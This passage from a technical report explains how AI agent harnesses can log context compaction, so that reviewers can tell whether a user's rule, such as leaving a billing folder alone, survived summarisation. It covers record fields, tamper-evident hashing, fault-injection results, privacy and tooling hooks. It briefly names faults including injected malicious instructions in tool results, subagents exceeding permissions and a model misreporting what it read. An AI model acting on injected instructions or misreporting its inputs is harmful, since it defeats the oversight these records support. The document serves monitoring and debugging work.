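An exact-match check can also pass when the summary has dropped the rule. If the summary said "billing folder: refactoring not started", the folder's name would match, but the agent would have no reason to leave the folder alone.

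Checking the rule itself therefore requires a model, since a summary may paraphrase it. Shah and Kathrotia propose this procedure:

1. Extract the constraints from the user's messages before the agent reads untrusted material, so that a malicious web page can't alter the list.
2. After compaction, ask a model whether the summary preserves each constraint.
3. If any constraint is missing, apply a fixed rule that blocks or repairs the summary.
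4. Save the prompt and output of the model-based check.

The saved output lets a reviewer check the model's verdict, especially if the output includes the sentence that supposedly preserves the rule. The list of constraints can also be incomplete. If the extractor missed the billing rule, no later check will report it as lost, so the record still needs a link to the full history.

### A record for the billing example

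The table gives a complete record of the compaction after call 60. The time and model names are invented. Segment numbers match the line numbers in the earlier session-file example, so s1 is the message with the rule and s192 is the summary.

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything leave the context? | Kind and trigger | Summarization, automatic |
| | Time and position | 14:32:07 UTC; after call 60, before call 61 |
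| | Tokens before and after | 160,000 and 10,000 |
| Did the context contain this item? | Segments before | System prompt, s1–s190 |
| | Segments after | System prompt, s192 |
| | Hashes | One for each segment, and one for each complete context |
| What replaced the old text? | Summary | s192, 6,000 tokens, with a link to the text |
| | Last segment the summarizer read | s190 |
| | Summarizer | Model A, with a link to the full prompt |
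| What did the context lose? | Identifiers from user messages | Before: "billing"; after: none |
| | Constraints before | c1: "do not touch the billing folder", from s1 |
| | Constraints after | None |
| | Checks | Exact: "billing" missing. Model B: c1 missing, with a link to its prompt and output |
| | Pinned text | None |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Hash of the previous record | Links this record to the one before it |

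The harness also writes a shorter record for each call. Starting from the complete list after compaction, the changes recorded for calls 61 to 75 give the context of call 75:

| Call | Segments in the context | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | System prompt, s192–s234 | 35,000 |

The reviewer can see that s1, the user's original message, isn't in this list. If the harness had pinned the rule, the pinned text would appear there as its own segment. According to the constraint list, the summary didn't restate the rule, and the reviewer can confirm this by reading s192.

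### Shah and Kathrotia's records and tests

Shah and Kathrotia use one format for eight kinds of transfer, meaning points at which the harness moves information from one place to another. Besides compaction, these include reading a tool result, saving something to memory, taking an action, and giving work to a subagent. Each record has up to six groups of fields:

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| (i) Event | The type of transfer, step, session, time, and hash of the previous record |
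| (ii) Authority | Who or what acted, for whom, and with which permissions or approvals |
| (iii) Input | Identifiers, hashes and trust labels of the segments that went in |
| (iv) Output | The same details for the segments that came out, with links to any full text |
| (v) Checks | The checks and their results, the constraints in force, and details specific to the transfer |
| (vi) Saved state | For actions and rollbacks, identifiers that link saved copies of files, history and memory to the server's cache |

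For a compaction, the fifth group lists the identifiers and constraints that the harness kept or dropped. The harness writes the records because the model may misreport what it read. The harness also stores them where the agent can't change them.

Including the previous record's hash makes tampering easier to detect. If someone deletes the record of the compaction after call 60, the hash in the next record no longer matches the record before it. A person who controls the whole store could still recalculate every later hash. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't cover that threat or a compromised harness.

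#### What the records cost

Shah and Kathrotia ran each of the eight recording functions 2,500 times. The function that records compaction was the slowest, with a median of 81.6 microseconds, because it compares identifiers across turns. The other medians were between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds. All of these times are negligible compared with writing the summary, which can take a minute or more. They cover only exact checks, not model-based checks, which add a model call.

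Compaction records averaged 530 bytes and records of all types averaged 524, so 1,000 records take up roughly half a megabyte. The stored text takes additional space, and screenshots can add hundreds of megabytes or more.

The compaction figures probably don't apply to long contexts. A 530-byte record has room for at most 16 SHA-256 hashes, while the billing record covers more than 190 segments. Listing all of their hashes in full would take about 6 KB. Comparing identifiers would also take longer with a longer history. Compaction records would still add little storage or time to a run, since even long runs seldom compact more than a few dozen times.

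#### Whether the records help find failures

To test whether these records help locate failures, Shah and Kathrotia created 240 runs with several steps each, half of them with a fault. There were 20 runs for each of six types of fault:

- A tool result contained malicious instructions and a forged source.
- Compaction dropped a constraint.
- Memory kept a claim but lost the limits on its use.
- The agent reused an old approval after a rollback.
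- A rollback left the server's cache in place.
- A subagent exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data.

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with spans in the style of OpenTelemetry. The last column gives the share of faulty runs in which the records identified the exact step that caused the failure:

| Records available | Faults detected | False alarms in normal runs | Causal step identified |
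|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Their full records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The share of causal steps identified was 98.3 percent with the full records. It fell to 83.3 percent without the before-and-after differences, to 65 percent without the links to approvals and caches, and to 48.3 percent without the lists of input and output segments.

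The fall to 83.3 percent understates how much the differences matter for compaction. The fall represents 18 of the 120 faulty runs, only 20 of which had a compaction fault. The numbers are consistent with the full records locating 18 of the 20 compaction faults and the reduced records locating none, though the paper doesn't break down the result this way.

The exact checks missed 10 faults, all of them constraints lost through paraphrase. With the full records, only 2 faults went undetected, so the model-based check seems to have caught 8 of those 10. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

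A check that detects 80 percent of lost rules can still wrongly report many rules as preserved if compaction removes rules often. Suppose the check never reports a surviving rule as lost. If compaction removes 15 percent of the relevant rules, as in the SWE-chat sessions, about 3 percent of the "preserved" verdicts will be wrong. If it removes 75 percent, as in the inbox experiment, 38 percent will be wrong. A reviewer should therefore read the summary before concluding from a "preserved" verdict that the model disobeyed the rule.

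#### What the test leaves open

Shah and Kathrotia built the faults, the recording software and the baseline themselves. The faults come from the same list of failures that the records were designed to capture, so the test shows that the design works on problems they anticipated. It gives little idea of how often people could use the records to find the cause of an unexpected failure in ordinary use.

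The paper's baseline may also underestimate what OpenTelemetry can record. It includes spans with times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but developers can opt in to recording the messages too. A reviewer could then compare the text from before and after a compaction and find some dropped constraints without special records.

The paper's limitations section recommends broader tests with live models, production systems, and agents that use websites and desktop programs. It also states that the cost of checking constraints with a model and the share of real failures such a check would catch have not been measured.

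### Sensitive text in the records

A reviewer needs the user's words to judge whether a summary preserved them, but those words may include private data. An early version of OpenTelemetry's conventions lists privacy, data volume and performance among the concerns about recording prompts.

Replacing the text with a hash doesn't always protect it. Someone who suspects that a user wrote "do not touch the billing folder" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the recorded hash. Anthropic exports the hash of an organization's settings only if the organization opts in, and explains that someone could uncover a short policy by hashing guesses.

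Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. Without the secret key, an outsider can't test guesses against these hashes. They would keep the full text that reviewers need in a separate store, encrypted or with restricted access.

The two stores also need compatible deletion dates. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. If a compaction record outlasts its transcript, a reviewer could still establish that segment s1 was missing from call 75 but could no longer read s1. An organization that wants to review old incidents has to keep the text as well, or at least the user's constraints and the summaries.

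### Hooks that run at compaction

Developers can collect part of this record now, because Claude Code and Codex both have hooks that run before and after compaction. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.129*, describes the Codex versions:

| Hook | Information in Claude Code | Information in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | Trigger, location of the transcript, and any instructions the user gave for the summary | Trigger, session and thread, number of turns, and token usage |
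| After compaction | Trigger, location of the transcript, and the summary | Session and thread, type of compaction, time, and token counts before and after |

In Claude Code, a developer could have the first hook save a copy of the transcript and the second save the summary. A script could then search the summary for the user's constraints. With the token counts from the compaction event, the developer would have most of what the record should include about the boundary and the replacement text.

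The Codex hooks provide enough information to record a good compaction boundary, but they don't provide the summary. Developers would have to look for the replacement history in the session file, where part of it may be encrypted.

Neither of the hooks that run after compaction can change the result. The hooks that run before it can postpone it, for instance until a script has saved the history. In Codex, according to Vaughan, any nonzero exit code postpones compaction by one turn, so a logging script that crashes could postpone it by accident.

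In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks compaction. The agent then continues without compacting if the context hasn't reached the limit, but the request fails if the API has already rejected it as too long. A developer therefore has to decide whether losing the record would be worse than stopping the agent.

Another Claude Code hook runs when a file of project instructions enters the context, and it can report compaction as the reason. Saving these events would show which instruction files Claude Code reloaded after a compaction. If the user had put a rule such as the billing restriction in a project file instead of the chat, the saved events would show whether Claude Code reloaded that file.

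### A shared format for the event

Claude Code sends its compaction event through OpenTelemetry, but under a name specific to Claude Code, `claude_code.compaction`. A viewer that supports several agents would need separate code to recognize each one's events.

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight standard operations, including chat, tool execution, retrieval and creating an agent, but not compaction. The conventions allow custom values, so a harness can label a span "compaction" today. But another harness might use "summarize" or "compress", and a viewer would have no standard way to match the labels. The conventions could solve this by defining a common name and fields for compaction.

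Work on these conventions has since moved to a separate project. OpenTelemetry (2026) created the project's repository on May 5, and it had 123 open issues by late May. The proposal to change the Agent Client Protocol has a similar aim for code editors.

A useful first version of a standard event could contain only the kind of compaction, its trigger, its position among the calls, the token counts, and identifiers for the contexts before and after. None of these fields contains conversation text, so the event would avoid most privacy and size concerns. Developers could turn on additional fields for the summary and the constraints.

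TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes an optional event in the conventions that can hold the chat history separately from the main trace. An organization could store this event under stricter access rules, and a compaction event could refer to the text in it.

A standard wouldn't help if harnesses recorded only summarization and left out less visible cuts. Readers could then assume that a trace with no compaction events showed what the model still had in context, even if some of the tool results in it had been removed.

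### What a viewer should draw

A viewer should draw a line across the conversation at each compaction boundary, labeled with the kind of compaction, the trigger and the token counts. The summary should appear directly below the line, labeled as written by a model. Pinned text should have a separate label and a link to its source.

Even with the boundary marked, the reviewer still has to work out which messages survived. The viewer should therefore show the context as it stood at whichever call the reviewer selects. It can show the rest of the history in gray, so the reviewer can read it without assuming that the model had it.

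In the billing example, selecting call 50 would show the user's rule in normal text. Selecting call 75 would turn the rule gray, along with everything else that was no longer in the model's context, and show the summary in normal text.

Search should work the same way. A search for "billing" at call 75 could return the user's message with the label "not in this context" and the agent's edit with the label "response to this context". A search that returned the rule from the history without a label would encourage the mistake the gray text is meant to prevent.

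The viewer could also draw a bar for each constraint, covering the calls whose context contained it. The bar for the billing rule would run from call 1 to call 60. If a summary restated the rule, the bar would continue, with a link to the restatement. The bar should also show any change in the rule's wording and any later permission from the user.

Recent versions of Claude Code make part of this possible. When a developer saves full requests to files, Claude Code also writes an index that links each response in the transcript to its request. A viewer can use the index to open the request that produced the edit at call 75. But Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions and that such links can break with any release. The saved requests also leave out the text of the model's earlier reasoning, so a viewer should mark that reasoning as hidden rather than absent.

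Many traces have no record of each call's context. For these, the viewer needs a third text style, besides normal and gray, to show that a message may or may not have been in the context.
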